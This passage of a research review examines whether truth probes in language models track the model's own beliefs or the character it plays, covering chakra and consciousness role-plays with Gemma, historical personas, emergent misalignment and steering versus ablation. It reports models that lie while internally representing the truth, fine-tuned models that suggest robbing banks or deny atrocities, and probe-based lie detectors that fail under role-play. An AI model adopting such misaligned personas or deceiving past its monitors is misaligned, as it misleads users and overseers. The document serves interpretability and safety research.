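Half of the questions have the answer "yes", so a model that guessed, or always said yes, would get about half of them right. To fall to 0%, Gemma had to answer consistently from the character's point of view. The change also spread to questions about what the model is, as one might expect of a character who claims to be a god, but it hardly affected questions about general facts.

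In both conversations, the researchers pasted in the chatbot's lines as if Gemma had written them. When they repeated the consciousness conversation with Gemma's own replies, the margin changed in a similar way, so the effect does not depend on whether Gemma wrote the replies.

The reversal also doesn't depend on the choice of layer. It appeared about a third of the way through the model, as soon as a probe could reliably separate true answers from false ones, and persisted in the later layers. Contrast-Consistent Search, which finds a direction without truth labels by looking for one that gives a question's two answers opposite scores, was even less reliable. After a long conversation, its directions often did worse than chance even on generic questions.

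The consciousness result is harder to interpret because nobody has settled whether language models have experiences. Lampinen and colleagues count denial as the factual answer. A model might deny having qualia because its developers trained it to, in which case the conversation could have replaced one learned way of talking about itself with another. Lampinen and colleagues chose the chakras conversation partly because its questions have less ambiguous answers, although Gemma got more than a fifth of them wrong before the conversation began.

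### Arguments, stories and the end of a role

In a third conversation, two copies of a language model argued about whether they were conscious. After a few turns, the margin swung back and forth depending on which side the model was playing. Ordinary persuasion doesn't easily explain this, because the arguments for both sides accumulate in the context, and the margin should settle or change slowly if the model weighed them all. But it might also swing if the model agreed with whichever argument it had read last.

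Stories had much less effect. The user asked for a science-fiction story, and the model's reply was one that Gemini 2.5 had written and the researchers had edited. Truth scores barely changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. They changed somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares its name with the model being tested, but still far less than in the conversations. Length alone probably doesn't explain the weak effect, since the user asked for ten pages for the sun story.

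Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the difference depends on whether the model has played a part or told an openly fictional story. That may be right, but their experiments also differ in whether the frame has ended when the user asks the questions. The sun story is over by then, so its scores correspond to after-story acceptance. In the chakras conversation, the role-play is still going, and a question about chakras is most naturally read as a question to the character. Those scores are closer to in-story acceptance, which can be high even if the model's own view has not changed. A fairer test would put the same claims into a story and a role-play of similar length, and score the claims both during and after each.

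The closest test of ending a role-play adds an exchange to the chakras conversation. The user says that the model has been undergoing evaluation and asks it to report anything problematic in its replies, and the model then criticises what it said about chakras. This moved the margin considerably back towards the factual answers, but did not bring it above zero. It also lowered the margin on generic questions, although accuracy on them stayed at about 95%. If the reversal belonged only to the character, dropping the character should have undone it, but one self-critical reply may not have been enough to make the model drop the character.

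These results come from only two stories and a handful of conversations, because each one needs its own set of questions. There is also no result for the chakra questions after an equally long conversation about something else. That control would be useful because irrelevant premises strongly affected Schouten and colleagues' probes, though unrelated chat is unlikely to produce a score of zero.

### Model size and steering

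The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed the same but somewhat weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter version showed little change. Larger models may adapt more to a conversation, or the smallest one may follow long conversations poorly. Qwen3 14B answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly without any conversation, so there was nothing for a conversation to reverse. The evidence beyond opposite day therefore comes from a single model family, Gemma.

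The margin cannot show whether truth scores influence Gemma's answers, because it comes from activations that the model computes after the answer is in the text. For a steering experiment, Lampinen and colleagues trained another direction at the token just before the answer, to predict whether the right answer was "yes". Adding this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "yes" to everything, both with no conversation and after the consciousness conversation. After the chakras conversation, adding it made Gemma more likely to answer "no".

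Testing the direction only on short prompts would not have revealed this, and a lie detector that relies on a fixed direction could fail in the same way. However, the steering result does not show that the answers depend on the truth scores in the main experiments, because it uses a different direction at a different token.

### A new role or a new belief

Lampinen and colleagues think the model's activations change to suit the role it is playing while its underlying knowledge or beliefs stay the same. Their main evidence is the swings during the argument and the similar results from replayed and live conversations. They offer this as an interpretation that fits their results and have not identified the mechanism.

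A competing explanation is that the conversation changes what the model believes. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, asked models for their views, had them debate, read or do research, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate with another model about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed 54.7% of its stated positions. When the other model tried to persuade it with relevant facts, GPT-5 changed 72.7%. Claude Sonnet 4 changed about a quarter in either case. Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers to survey questions on political issues after reading up to 80,000 words of political writing, and 10.8% after doing its own research on the web.

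Geng and colleagues also gave the models tasks in which the choice of a tool implied an opinion. These choices shifted too, though not always by as much as the stated views. But "belief" in their study means what a model says or does, and they leave its internal representations to future work. The debates also somewhat resemble role-play, since each model has to take a side. The reading experiments are better evidence of a change of belief, because they assign no role. But hiding up to 200 of the sentences most relevant to the survey topics did not consistently reduce the shift, so the models do not seem to have been weighing particular pieces of evidence.

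Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, also write of changing beliefs, but they mean the model's belief about which "latent concept", such as a persona, applies to the text. In their account, the model starts with some odds that a persona applies, and each exchange multiplies them:

new odds = starting odds × (probability of the text if the persona applies ÷ probability if it does not)

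Suppose the odds that the speaker is a mystic start at 1 to 1,000, and each exchange is four times as likely to come from a mystic as from the usual Assistant. After three exchanges the odds are 64 to 1,000, a probability of 6%. After five the probability is 51%, and after seven it is 94%. Most of the change happens within a few exchanges, even though each one is equally strong evidence. Real models give repeated evidence less weight, so the change usually takes longer.

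Bigelow and colleagues tested this with up to 128 example answers in the voice of a persona such as a narcissist or a moral nihilist. Their formula's predictions for Llama-3.1-8B had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities on held-out data. They did not measure truth scores, but if their account extends to the chakras conversation, Gemma became confident that a mystic was speaking without necessarily changing its view of chakras. This is compatible with the role-play reading.

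The refitted probe may track what the current speaker sincerely accepts. A player in the opposite-day control knows the real answer and says the reverse as part of a game, while the mystic means what he says. Such a probe would stay accurate on opposite day and reverse its scores in the chakras conversation, and the refitted probe did both. This would fit the separate-sets hypothesis, with truth scores that depend on the persona. But opposite day is only one way to separate truth from the expected answer, and the probe may have learned something that holds up only under that prompt.

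A score taken at the model's answer may instead reflect the model's commitment to that answer. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on a model's first answers to factual questions and tracked its score after the user replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the score rose both when the model switched to the right answer and when it stuck to a wrong one. This is weak support, because four of the other models did not show the pattern on held-out questions. Where the score is taken may also matter. Sturgeon and colleagues found little change with prompted historical characters, but they took their scores at the end of a statement in the user's turn.

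### From a normal order to a reversed one

When truth scores reverse and the margin is strongly negative, the model still separates true answers from false ones but puts them in the opposite order. If it had lost the distinction, the margin would be near zero. In the chakras conversation, however, the model could separate them this way by sorting answers into those for and against chakras.

Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, traced such a reversal through the layers of Llama-3.1-8B. They told the model either to answer honestly or to lie, and computed a separate truth direction for each instruction at every layer. Once the true and false statements had separated, the two directions were nearly parallel. From about the ninth layer, the lying direction began to turn away from the honest one, and in the later layers it pointed almost the opposite way. The same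 thing happened when the model had to agree with a user's mistaken opinion, and when it played roles such as a salesperson working on commission, without any instruction to lie.

On this account, the model first retrieves the fact and then transforms it to suit the task. This also happens outside lying. When the model had to say whether an object was to the left or right from another person's position, its left-right direction rotated in a similar way. For questions that the model reliably got wrong from ignorance, true and false were harder to separate even before any transformation, and there was no clear direction to rotate.

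A few attention heads, the units that move information between tokens, seem to be responsible for this rotation. When Yang and colleagues copied the average activations of the most influential heads from lying runs into honest runs, the answers shifted towards lies and the truth direction rotated too. Copying activations from the same number of random heads had almost no effect. They conclude that the rotation and the lies have a common cause, but this doesn't show that the rotation produces the lies.

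This is good evidence that a model can keep the real answer and still produce a false one, as the single-store hypothesis requires. The chakras conversation has not provided the same evidence, because the reversal was already present in the earliest layers where Lampinen and colleagues' probes worked reliably. The scores might have the normal order in earlier layers that the probes could not read, or a long role-play might change how the model retrieves the fact.

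## What taking on a character changes inside a model

Sturgeon and colleagues studied role-play on a larger scale than the Gemma experiments, with characters whose beliefs are easier to establish. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3 8B take on 15 historical characters, with methods ranging from a short prompt to several rounds of training. They measured whether the models came to treat the characters' false beliefs as true.

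### Two kinds of falsehood

Ten of the characters are real people, including Darwin, Ada Lovelace, Thucydides and Richard Nixon. The other five are types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, which depend less on one person's biography. Fictional characters are harder to use because, as Sturgeon and colleagues point out, we don't really know what Voldemort is supposed to believe. For a historical figure, we can infer many beliefs from the science of the period, and a present-day model can identify which were wrong.

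A language model wrote 120 statements of each type for each character. These are examples for Darwin:

| | Darwin would accept it | Darwin would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| **False today** | The aether transmits light | The Sun orbits the Earth |
| **True today** | Species evolve by natural selection | The continents drift |

The main comparison is between the two kinds of false statement, which Sturgeon and colleagues call *era-believed* (the aether) and *era-false* (the Sun). A probe that detects only present-day truth should score both alike, whichever character the model is playing. If the aether's score rises and the Sun's doesn't, the character's acceptance of the aether has probably affected the score. If both rise, the model may have become more willing to accept any falsehood, or the prompt may have shifted every score. Comparing the aether only with true statements could not separate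 these explanations.

The two kinds of falsehood cover similar topics but are not equally plausible, since well-informed people once believed in the aether. Sturgeon and colleagues therefore measure how much each score *changes* when the model takes on the character.

### From a prompt to a trained character

The simplest method is a *system prompt*, a block of instructions placed before the conversation. The prompt for Darwin describes his period, his manner of speaking and the limits of his knowledge, and tells the model never to break character. Another method fills the context with up to 32 questions about the character's life, each with a first-person answer, without naming the character.

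For persona fine-tuning, Sturgeon and colleagues trained each model on 300 answers that Claude Sonnet 4 had written in character. The questions were the same for all 15 characters, and some had nothing to do with science. For example, one question asked about a smell that takes the character back somewhere, and Darwin recalled the forests of Brazil.

The most thorough method is Open Character Training, which Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, developed for giving a chatbot a new default personality. It has three steps:

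1. The researchers write a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements describing the character.
2. A second model, the teacher, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without it. Training then makes the teacher's answers more likely and the model's own answers less likely.
3. The model writes about its new character and holds conversations with itself, and then trains on the results. Maiya and colleagues used 10,000 self-descriptions and 2,000 conversations for each character.

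Maiya and colleagues compare the aim of training a character into a model to changing how an actor behaves offstage. They told models to ignore any role-play and answer as their real selves, then had a classifier guess the character from the answer. On average, the classifier recognised trained characters more reliably than prompted ones. In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply and the trained model continued the conversation. For Llama 3.1 8B, the classifier scored 0.95 out of 1 after all three training steps, but 0.79 without the last step. These tests mostly concern manner, such as sarcasm or warmth, which can change without changing what a model believes about physics, for example.

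Sturgeon and colleagues also checked whether Llama had taken on the historical characters by asking it who it was. It answered in character 100% of the time with a system prompt and 98.4% of the time after persona fine-tuning, so a small change in truth scores with either method would not mean that it had ignored the role. With the 32 biographical examples, it answered in character only 50.4% of the time. The examples worked well for famous people but not at all for some obscure ones.

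### Emergent misalignment as a comparison

*Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that results from narrow training. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and the model began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) produced the same effect by training models on bad advice about health, law and other subjects. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

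Sturgeon and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on about 7,000 examples of bad medical advice. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers to 6% of open-ended questions, up from none before the training. They then scored its reactions to false statements in 13 categories, from Holocaust denial to simple geography. Most of these categories are unrelated to medicine, so any change in their scores must have spread from the medical training.

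### How far false claims move towards true

Training can turn a model's truth direction, so Sturgeon and colleagues fitted a new probe to each fine-tuned model. Raw scores from different probes are not comparable, and they put them on a common scale:

calibrated score = (raw score − average for false statements) / (average for true statements − average for false statements)

On the calibrated scale, the average false statement scores 0 and the average true one scores 1. The *lift* is the change in a statement's calibrated score after training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original probe gives false statements an average of −4, true ones 6 and the aether claim −1. The claim's calibrated score is 3/10 = 0.30. After training, the new probe gives averages of −3 and 5, and the claim gets −0.2, so its calibrated score is 2.8/8 = 0.35. The lift is 0.05, although the raw score rose by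 0.8.

These are the main results for Llama:

| Training | False statements scored | Lift |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | Era-believed | +0.05 |
| Open Character Training | Era-believed | +0.124 |
| Emergent misalignment | Denial of atrocities and praise for their perpetrators | +0.28 |

Persona fine-tuning barely raised the average score of era-believed claims, such as the one about the aether, to 0.43 from what must have been about 0.38. These claims were already more than a third of the way to true before fine-tuning, perhaps because old scientific errors sound more like facts than random falsehoods do.

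The three lifts are not strictly comparable, however. The figure for Open Character Training subtracts any movement in era-false claims and comes from layer 30. At layer 56, which Sturgeon and colleagues used for emergent misalignment, the figure was +0.201. Layer 56 is also the safer choice because they train their probes on plain text but apply them to chat-formatted text, and at layer 30 the original probe could no longer separate true statements from false ones in that format.

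The figure for emergent misalignment averages the two categories that changed most. The average lift across all 13 categories was about +0.11, and simple facts hardly changed. Some of the statements are partly value judgements, such as the claim that Hitler was a "visionary leader", so higher scores for them could reflect different values rather than different factual beliefs. But that can't explain the +0.29 lift for the denial of atrocities, because those statements are about what happened.

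More training does not seem to explain the difference between role-play and emergent misalignment. Sturgeon and colleagues trained Llama on 7,049 answers in the voice of Ada Lovelace, with the same settings they used for the bad medical advice. The lift was +0.17 for Lovelace and +0.44 for the medical advice. With 4,000 examples of each, the lift was −0.03 for Lovelace and +0.18 for the medical advice. This control used only one character, and the results vary with the amount of training.

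### The protection gap

Sturgeon and colleagues also report a *protection gap*, which compares the two kinds of falsehood directly:

protection gap = change in era-believed score − change in era-false score

On Llama, the gap was +0.93 for persona fine-tuning, +0.86 for the system prompt, +0.56 for Open Character Training and +0.46 for the biographical examples. These gaps are in the probe's raw units, so they can't be compared directly with the lifts, and +0.93 doesn't mean that a claim moved 93% of the way to true.

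The gap can be positive even when the character's beliefs score lower than before. At layer 30, the system prompt lowered the scores of era-believed claims, the character's false beliefs, by 0.91 and those of era-false claims by 1.88, which gives a gap of −0.91 − (−1.88) = +0.97. Simple, timeless truths fell by 2.38, also more than the character's false beliefs.

Part of the gap also depends little on which character the model takes on. When Sturgeon and colleagues gave Llama biographical examples from the *other* characters' lives, the gap was +0.67, compared with +0.88 for the right character's examples at the same layer. Neutral facts, such as that Antarctica is the driest continent, produced a gap of about +0.35. For Llama, a description of anyone's life in the past may be enough to make old beliefs a little more acceptable. In Qwen, only the right character's examples had a positive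 effect.

### Defending a claim and reasoning from it

Besides using probes, Sturgeon and colleagues looked for belief with two tests of behaviour. Both begin by inserting a false claim into the conversation as if the model had already said it. In the *challenge* test, the user replies, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree," and a second language model judges whether the first maintains the claim. In the *downstream reasoning* test, the user asks a question whose answer depends on the claim. For a claim about the aether, the question might be whether light could cross completely empty space.

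| Llama after | Defends the false claim | Reasons from it |
|---|---|---|
| Persona fine-tuning | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Open Character Training | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 56% | 82% |

In one exchange, a model fine-tuned to speak as Darwin asserted that the aether carries light. When the user challenged it, the model replied that he was "no physicist" and should not have spoken with such certainty. It gave up the claim while staying in character, which Sturgeon and colleagues take as a sign that the model was not committed to the claim.

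But the retraction was also in character, since Darwin's system prompt describes him as modest and willing to acknowledge uncertainty, and he was speaking outside his own field. Modesty cannot explain all of the retractions, because the same fine-tuned characters defended, 64.9% of the time, claims that were true and that their era accepted, but defended era-false claims only 0.5% of the time. The character therefore had some influence on which falsehoods the model would defend, but whether a claim was true mattered much more.

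After Open Character Training, the model defended its character's false beliefs about as stubbornly as the misaligned model defended its own falsehoods. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than the original model. These results could reflect acting rather than a change of belief, because the system prompt still told the model to be Darwin during the tests. The frame had not ended in the chakras conversation either. The low rates after persona fine-tuning are easier to interpret, because that model gave up most of the claims despite instructions to stay in character.

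The misaligned model had no historical character to play, so acting on instructions can't explain its 56%. However, that figure covers 390 statements from all 13 categories, including controls such as "Paris is the capital city of Germany". The model defended falsehoods at high rates in every category, even where their truth scores had barely changed. In an appendix, Sturgeon and colleagues interpret this as general rigidity rather than a specific sign of misaligned beliefs. But the model defended true statements only 35% of the time, so it was not simply refusing to back down. The 56% is good evidence that training changed how the model responds to challenges, but weak evidence that the model came to believe any particular falsehood.

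### How far to trust the truth scores

If truth scores measure belief, a model should defend higher-scoring claims more often. Sturgeon and colleagues tested this on 1,800 era-believed claims after persona fine-tuning. The defence rate rose from about 7% for claims one standard deviation below the average score to 27% for claims one above it. Within each character, the correlation between score and defence averaged 0.21, so the scores account for only about 4% (0.21 squared) of the variation in whether the model defended a claim.

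The link may be weak partly because the researchers ran each exchange only once and took the scores from layer 30, where the probe works poorly on chat-formatted text. But even a stronger correlation would not show that the model uses its truth score, because a plausible claim might be both easier to defend and higher-scoring. Using the change in each score, which partly controls for plausibility, lowered the correlation to 0.15. The misaligned model showed no relationship within categories.

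The truth direction also rotates, which Sturgeon and colleagues suggest may be a sign of a changed worldview. They contrast persona fine-tuning, where the old and new directions had a cosine similarity of 0.97, with emergent misalignment, where it was 0.58. But the first figure comes from layer 30 and the second from layer 56. At layer 56, the similarity was 0.82 for persona fine-tuning and 0.40 for Open Character Training, so Open Character Training rotated the direction more than emergent misalignment did, despite its smaller lift. Ying and colleagues' objection to ordinary cosine similarity also applies here, since two directions can have a low similarity and still sort statements alike.

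*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) describes a similar experiment but concludes that training had not rotated the model's "honesty" direction. The researchers extracted this direction from Llama 3.3 70B, made the model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, and then steered it along the original direction. In one version, the model's score on an honesty test rose from 46.2% to 79.4%, and its rate of misaligned answers fell from 40.7% to 24.2%. The two results are compatible, because honesty and truth may have separate directions, and steering can still work after a partial rotation.

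A new probe might pick up some property other than truth, so Sturgeon and colleagues also scored the trained models with the original probe. For emergent misalignment, the lift on denial of atrocities was +0.29 with the new probe and +0.48 with the original, so the new probe did not create the effect. For Open Character Training at layer 56, the lift fell from +0.201 with the new probe to +0.04 with the original. It rose to +0.39 when they kept the original probe's direction but reset the 0 and 1 points of its scale for the trained model. The effect is positive by every method, but its size is very uncertain.

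The conclusion that ordinary role-play is shallow has better support. Persona fine-tuning barely changed the truth scores, and the model gave up most of the character's false claims after one mild challenge. Scoring statements in the user's turn is also less of a concern than it seemed, because Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they put the statements in the model's own turn. But they tested a prompt with a single statement, and a long conversation like the one about chakras might have a larger effect.

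### A changed worldview or another character

Sturgeon and colleagues suggest that persona fine-tuning selects a character the model already contains, while emergent misalignment gives the model a different worldview. But there is good evidence that emergent misalignment also involves a character. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after harmful training using a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that breaks activations into many features, of which only a few are active at once. A feature they call the "toxic persona" became more active after the training. Steering the original model towards this feature caused misalignment, and steering the misaligned models away from it made them less misaligned. Some misaligned reasoning models also mentioned a "bad boy" persona in their written reasoning.

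In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Steering single features made aligned models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. When they searched a million web documents for the sources of these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Emergent misalignment may therefore be partly role-play learned from fiction, in which the model plays a villain instead of the Assistant without being asked to. On the separate-sets hypothesis, the higher truth scores for atrocity denial would then reflect the villain's beliefs.

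If the Assistant's beliefs survive underneath the character, they should be easy to bring back. Wang and colleagues restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless examples. Such a quick recovery isn't strong evidence that the old beliefs were intact, though, because it may depend on superficial features of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) found that a misaligned Qwen model seemed to recover after only 40 examples of good financial advice, but the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. Once the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

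Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) challenge the idea of a changed worldview more directly in *Knowingly Wrong*. They took 12 facts that Qwen3.6-27B knew and, for each one, trained a separate copy of the model to assert a false version, using answers with no harmful content. All the copies learned to state the falsehood, but those whose truth scores still favoured the real fact were the most misaligned. The correlations were 0.96 and 0.77 on two sets of questions, though a fact about Pluto did not fit the pattern. When the training answers came from a coherent account of a world where the falsehood was true, the model accepted it more deeply and was less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts.

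So a model can become misaligned by learning to say things it still represents as false, but Sturgeon and colleagues found more misalignment where false claims scored as more true. These results may be compatible because the two studies scored different claims. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues scored the fact they had trained the model to get wrong, while Sturgeon and colleagues scored claims about atrocities, which the medical training did not cover. Training a model to lie about one subject could leave its knowledge of that subject intact but teach it to act as a dishonest character, whose other opinions would then score as more true. Neither study tests this explanation.

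Whether a model appears to have accepted false claims also depends on the measure used. In another experiment, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen on increasingly wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. Afterwards, a truth probe had more trouble separating the kind of wrong answer used in training from the truth, which suggests that the model had partly accepted the errors. But Qwen's multiple-choice probabilities still favoured the truth.

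Training a model to play a character can evidently give it attitudes that persist in other roles, without much effect on what it knows. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) describes models trained only to play an ordinary person talking to a counsellor. When they played other roles, the shift in their beliefs was still 44% to 88% as large as in the trained role, and it affected their behaviour on unrelated tasks. In two of the three models, though, accuracy on factual questions was almost the same whether the instilled beliefs were negative or positive.

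*To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?* tests whether the default assistant can have false beliefs that the underlying model does not share. The experimenters trained Qwen3-32B on about 20,000 synthetic documents saying that Qwen3 believes a certain claim and that the claim is false. For several harmless claims, such as an error about a biochemical role of lipoic acid, the model answered as if the claim were true more often when its system prompt called it Qwen3 than when the prompt called it Claude.

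This is what the single-store hypothesis predicts if the model records both that the claim is false and that Qwen3 accepts it. But the model may have taken "You are Qwen3" as an instruction to imitate the Qwen3 in the documents, and an explicit request to role-play as Qwen3 had the strongest effect. Even if it was playing Qwen3, the model was much less likely to adopt a false belief that could harm the user, such as one about when a toxic gas can form.

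## Whether a model's answers depend on its truth scores

Sturgeon and colleagues found only a weak link between a false claim's truth score and whether the model would defend the claim, possibly because the model doesn't use the information the probe detects to write its answers. A probe's training doesn't require it to find information that the model relies on, so it could predict every answer correctly from a by-product of the computation behind them.

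In 2023, researchers compared two ways of getting a model's verdict on a factual statement. One was to ask the model and record the probability it gave to "yes", and the other was to probe its activations. The two methods sometimes disagreed, and probes tended to be more accurate. For example, one model gave a high probability to "yes" when asked whether Sting, the singer of The Police, is a police officer. Some people had concluded from such disagreements that models know the truth and say something else.

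In many cases, probes did better than the model's own answers because they were better calibrated on uncertain questions, meaning that their probabilities were closer to how often they were right, and not because they were confidently right more often. If a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.53 and a probe gives it 0.47, they count as disagreeing, but it would be odd to accuse the model of lying when neither is close to certain. In some other cases, the model and the probe did well on different questions, and combining them gave better results than either alone. This suggests that a model's answers leave out some information that a probe can read. To find out what information the answers do use, an experimenter has to intervene on the activations.

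### What steering and ablation can each show

Steering tests whether a direction *can* change an answer, while ablation tests whether the answer *needs* it. If u is a truth direction of length 1, ablation replaces the activations h with

h_new = h − (h·u)u

This sets the component along u to zero and leaves everything else alone.

A direction can do well under steering and poorly under ablation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model decides whether to call a claim true from just two quantities. One is t, the component along the truth direction, and the other is r, which depends on the role that the model is playing:

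log-odds of answering "true" = 0.2t + r

If t and r for the aether claim were both −2 in a plain conversation and +2 when the model plays Darwin, a probe that reads t would predict the answer perfectly.

| Condition | t | r | Log-odds | Chance of answering "true" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | −2 | −2 | −2.4 | 8.3% |
| Playing Darwin | 2 | 2 | 2.4 | 91.7% |
| Plain question, t ablated | 0 | −2 | −2.0 | 11.9% |
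| Playing Darwin, t ablated | 0 | 2 | 2.0 | 88.1% |
| Plain question, t steered by +20 | 18 | −2 | 1.6 | 83.2% |

Playing Darwin raises the chance of "true" by 83.4 percentage points normally and by 76.2 points after the truth direction is ablated, so ablation reduces the role's effect by only about 9%. Steering along the same direction does make the model affirm the aether in a plain conversation, but this takes a push of 20, five times the change in t that playing Darwin causes. The steering result alone would suggest that this model's answers depend on the truth direction, but the ablation result suggests that they hardly do.

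Ablation can also mislead. If a model stores the same information along several directions, removing one may change little even though the model relies on the information. Researchers testing the truthfulness spectrum hypothesis found five truth directions at right angles to one another, so this is a real possibility. Ablation can also change a model's answers when the model doesn't use the truth direction, if that direction overlaps with another that the model does use. If the two have a cosine similarity of 0.3, ablating the truth direction also removes 9% (0.3 squared) of a signal along the other, and the resulting effect may be wrongly attributed to the truth direction.

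### A scholar in the year 1500

In November 2026, Aniket Ghosh (2026), in *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, applied ablation to role-play. Ghosh told models from four families, Qwen, Llama, Gemma and OLMo, to take on the persona of a European scholar living in 1500. The test claims were falsehoods that people believed at the time. (Nearly every scholar of 1500 thought that the Sun went round the Earth, for instance, and Copernicus did not publish his alternative until 1543.)

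The models said that 3% to 6% of these falsehoods were true without the scholar persona, and 41% to 89% with it. The claims' truth scores also shifted towards "true" with the persona. The probe results alone would be fairly good evidence that the scholar has his own set of beliefs.

But when Ghosh removed the truth directions, the persona's effect on the answers shrank by only 0% to 13%. For example, if a model affirmed 5% of the falsehoods normally and 65% as the scholar, the largest reduction, 13%, would remove about 8 of the 60 points the persona added, and the scholar would still affirm about 57%.

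Ghosh also trained a truth probe at the position where the model generates its answer. Its scores correlated with the answers at 0.82 to 0.94, so they could account statistically for 67% to 88% of the variation in the answers (the squares of those correlations). In the causal test, the same probe accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect. The most likely explanation is that the persona prompt changes both the truth score and the answer, mostly through separate mechanisms.

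As expected, a probe can predict the answer well at that position, because the model has almost finished computing it. But the answer depends surprisingly little on the direction the probe uses. Ghosh concludes that most of the effect comes from some other feature that the persona introduces at the answer position. The results were similar when the models wrote full sentences and when they were fine-tuned with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights.

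Ghosh is fairly confident about the effect but less certain about the mechanism, and used only linear probes. A model could represent truth non-linearly, in a way that removing a few directions wouldn't erase, or have redundant copies along directions the probes missed. In either case, its answers might still depend on a representation of truth.

The interpretation also depends heavily on how the same ablation affects plain answers. If a model without its truth directions can still say that the Sun does not go round the Earth, those directions are by-products whether or not the model is playing a role, and the experiment reveals little about role-play in particular. If its plain answers get worse while the scholar's stay the same, the model uses its truth representation to answer as the Assistant and something else to answer as the scholar.

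The result doesn't fit the separate-sets hypothesis well. The truth scores follow the persona, as that hypothesis predicts, but removing what the probe detects should then have removed the scholar's opinions too. The single-store hypothesis also has a problem, because it predicts that a falsehood's truth score will stay low in every frame. A defender of the single-store hypothesis could say that the probe partly measures how acceptable a claim is in context, and that Ghosh's unidentified feature is the frame's label. That is plausible, but someone would have to find the feature and show that it works like a label.

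*The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that probes and steering vectors target a model's answers rather than concepts such as truth. This would explain why truth scores change when the scholar's answers change. The hypothesis doesn't explain why the answers persist when Ghosh removes what the probe at the answer position detects.

### Steering that does change behaviour

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, reach a more favourable conclusion about truth directions. They tested models against Herrmann and Levinstein's four conditions, using linear probes on single attention heads and on the *residual stream*, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Large models did well on accuracy and moderately on coherence. Steering along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behaviour, which Mendozza and Søgaard count as meeting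 the use condition. Training on varied data gave truth directions that were consistent across subjects, as uniformity requires. They conclude that models can have beliefs on some philosophical accounts, such as minimal functionalism, which roughly identifies a belief by what it does.

Their steering result and Ghosh's ablation result can both be right. As in the invented example, strong steering along a truth direction may change a model's answers even if that direction normally contributes little to them. The two studies may also have changed different behaviours, since a direction that affects plain answers may have little influence on a scholar's answers.

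The result may also depend on which part of the model the experimenter steers. *COMPASS* (2026) distinguishes attention heads that only encode whether an answer is correct from heads that change the answer when someone intervenes on them. Many heads are of the first kind, but few are of the second. A probe may work equally well on either kind, so an experimenter can't use its accuracy to choose which heads to steer. Mendozza and Søgaard's results were particularly encouraging for single heads, perhaps because some of those heads are among the few that change the answer.

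The method for finding a direction also affects the result. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for deception, a property related to truth, in its steering tables. A useful direction should raise the model's deception readout when the push is positive and lower it when the push is negative.

| Direction and test set | Push of −2 | Push of −1 | Push of +1 | Push of +2 |
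|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass-mean, same kind of data as in training | −0.23 | −0.07 | +0.30 | +1.53 |
| Logistic regression, same kind of data as in training | +0.37 | +0.23 | −0.01 | +0.13 |
| Mass-mean, role-play | +0.12 | −0.02 | +0.13 | +0.35 |

On familiar data, positive pushes along the mass-mean direction raised the readout and negative pushes lowered it, but a strong push either way along the logistic regression direction raised it. In role-play, the strongest positive push along the mass-mean direction had less than a quarter of its former effect, and the strongest negative push raised the readout instead of lowering it. So a direction that successfully steers a model in one frame may not work in another.

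Retractions provide better evidence that truth-like directions affect what a model says. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) describes models that could take back their own wrong answers but rarely did so. Steering along a belief direction changed whether they retracted. Belief still influenced retraction after fine-tuning, when more accurate beliefs led to better retractions. A model might therefore make little use of the truth direction when it first answers, but use it when it reconsiders that answer. This would make Ghosh's result compatible with a causal role for truth scores, although confirming it would require ablating the direction during both stages.

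### What counts as using a belief

The disagreement is partly about what the use condition requires. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026), which applies Herrmann and Levinstein's conditions to claims about emotion in language models, counts a representation as used if altering it systematically changes the model's behaviour. Steering can produce such a change. But Herrmann and Levinstein define use more strictly. They require that the model *tend* to use the representation, in a role appropriate for belief, to determine what it writes, and a tendency concerns ordinary runs, when nobody is adding anything to the activations.

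On the stricter reading, Mendozza and Søgaard have shown that truth directions can guide behaviour, and Ghosh has given evidence that they contribute little to a persona's answers. A functionalist should care about Ghosh's finding, because a state that could play the role of belief but normally doesn't is a poor candidate for a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein also suggest a check that doesn't require steering: a model should generally get better at its tasks when its beliefs change from false to true.

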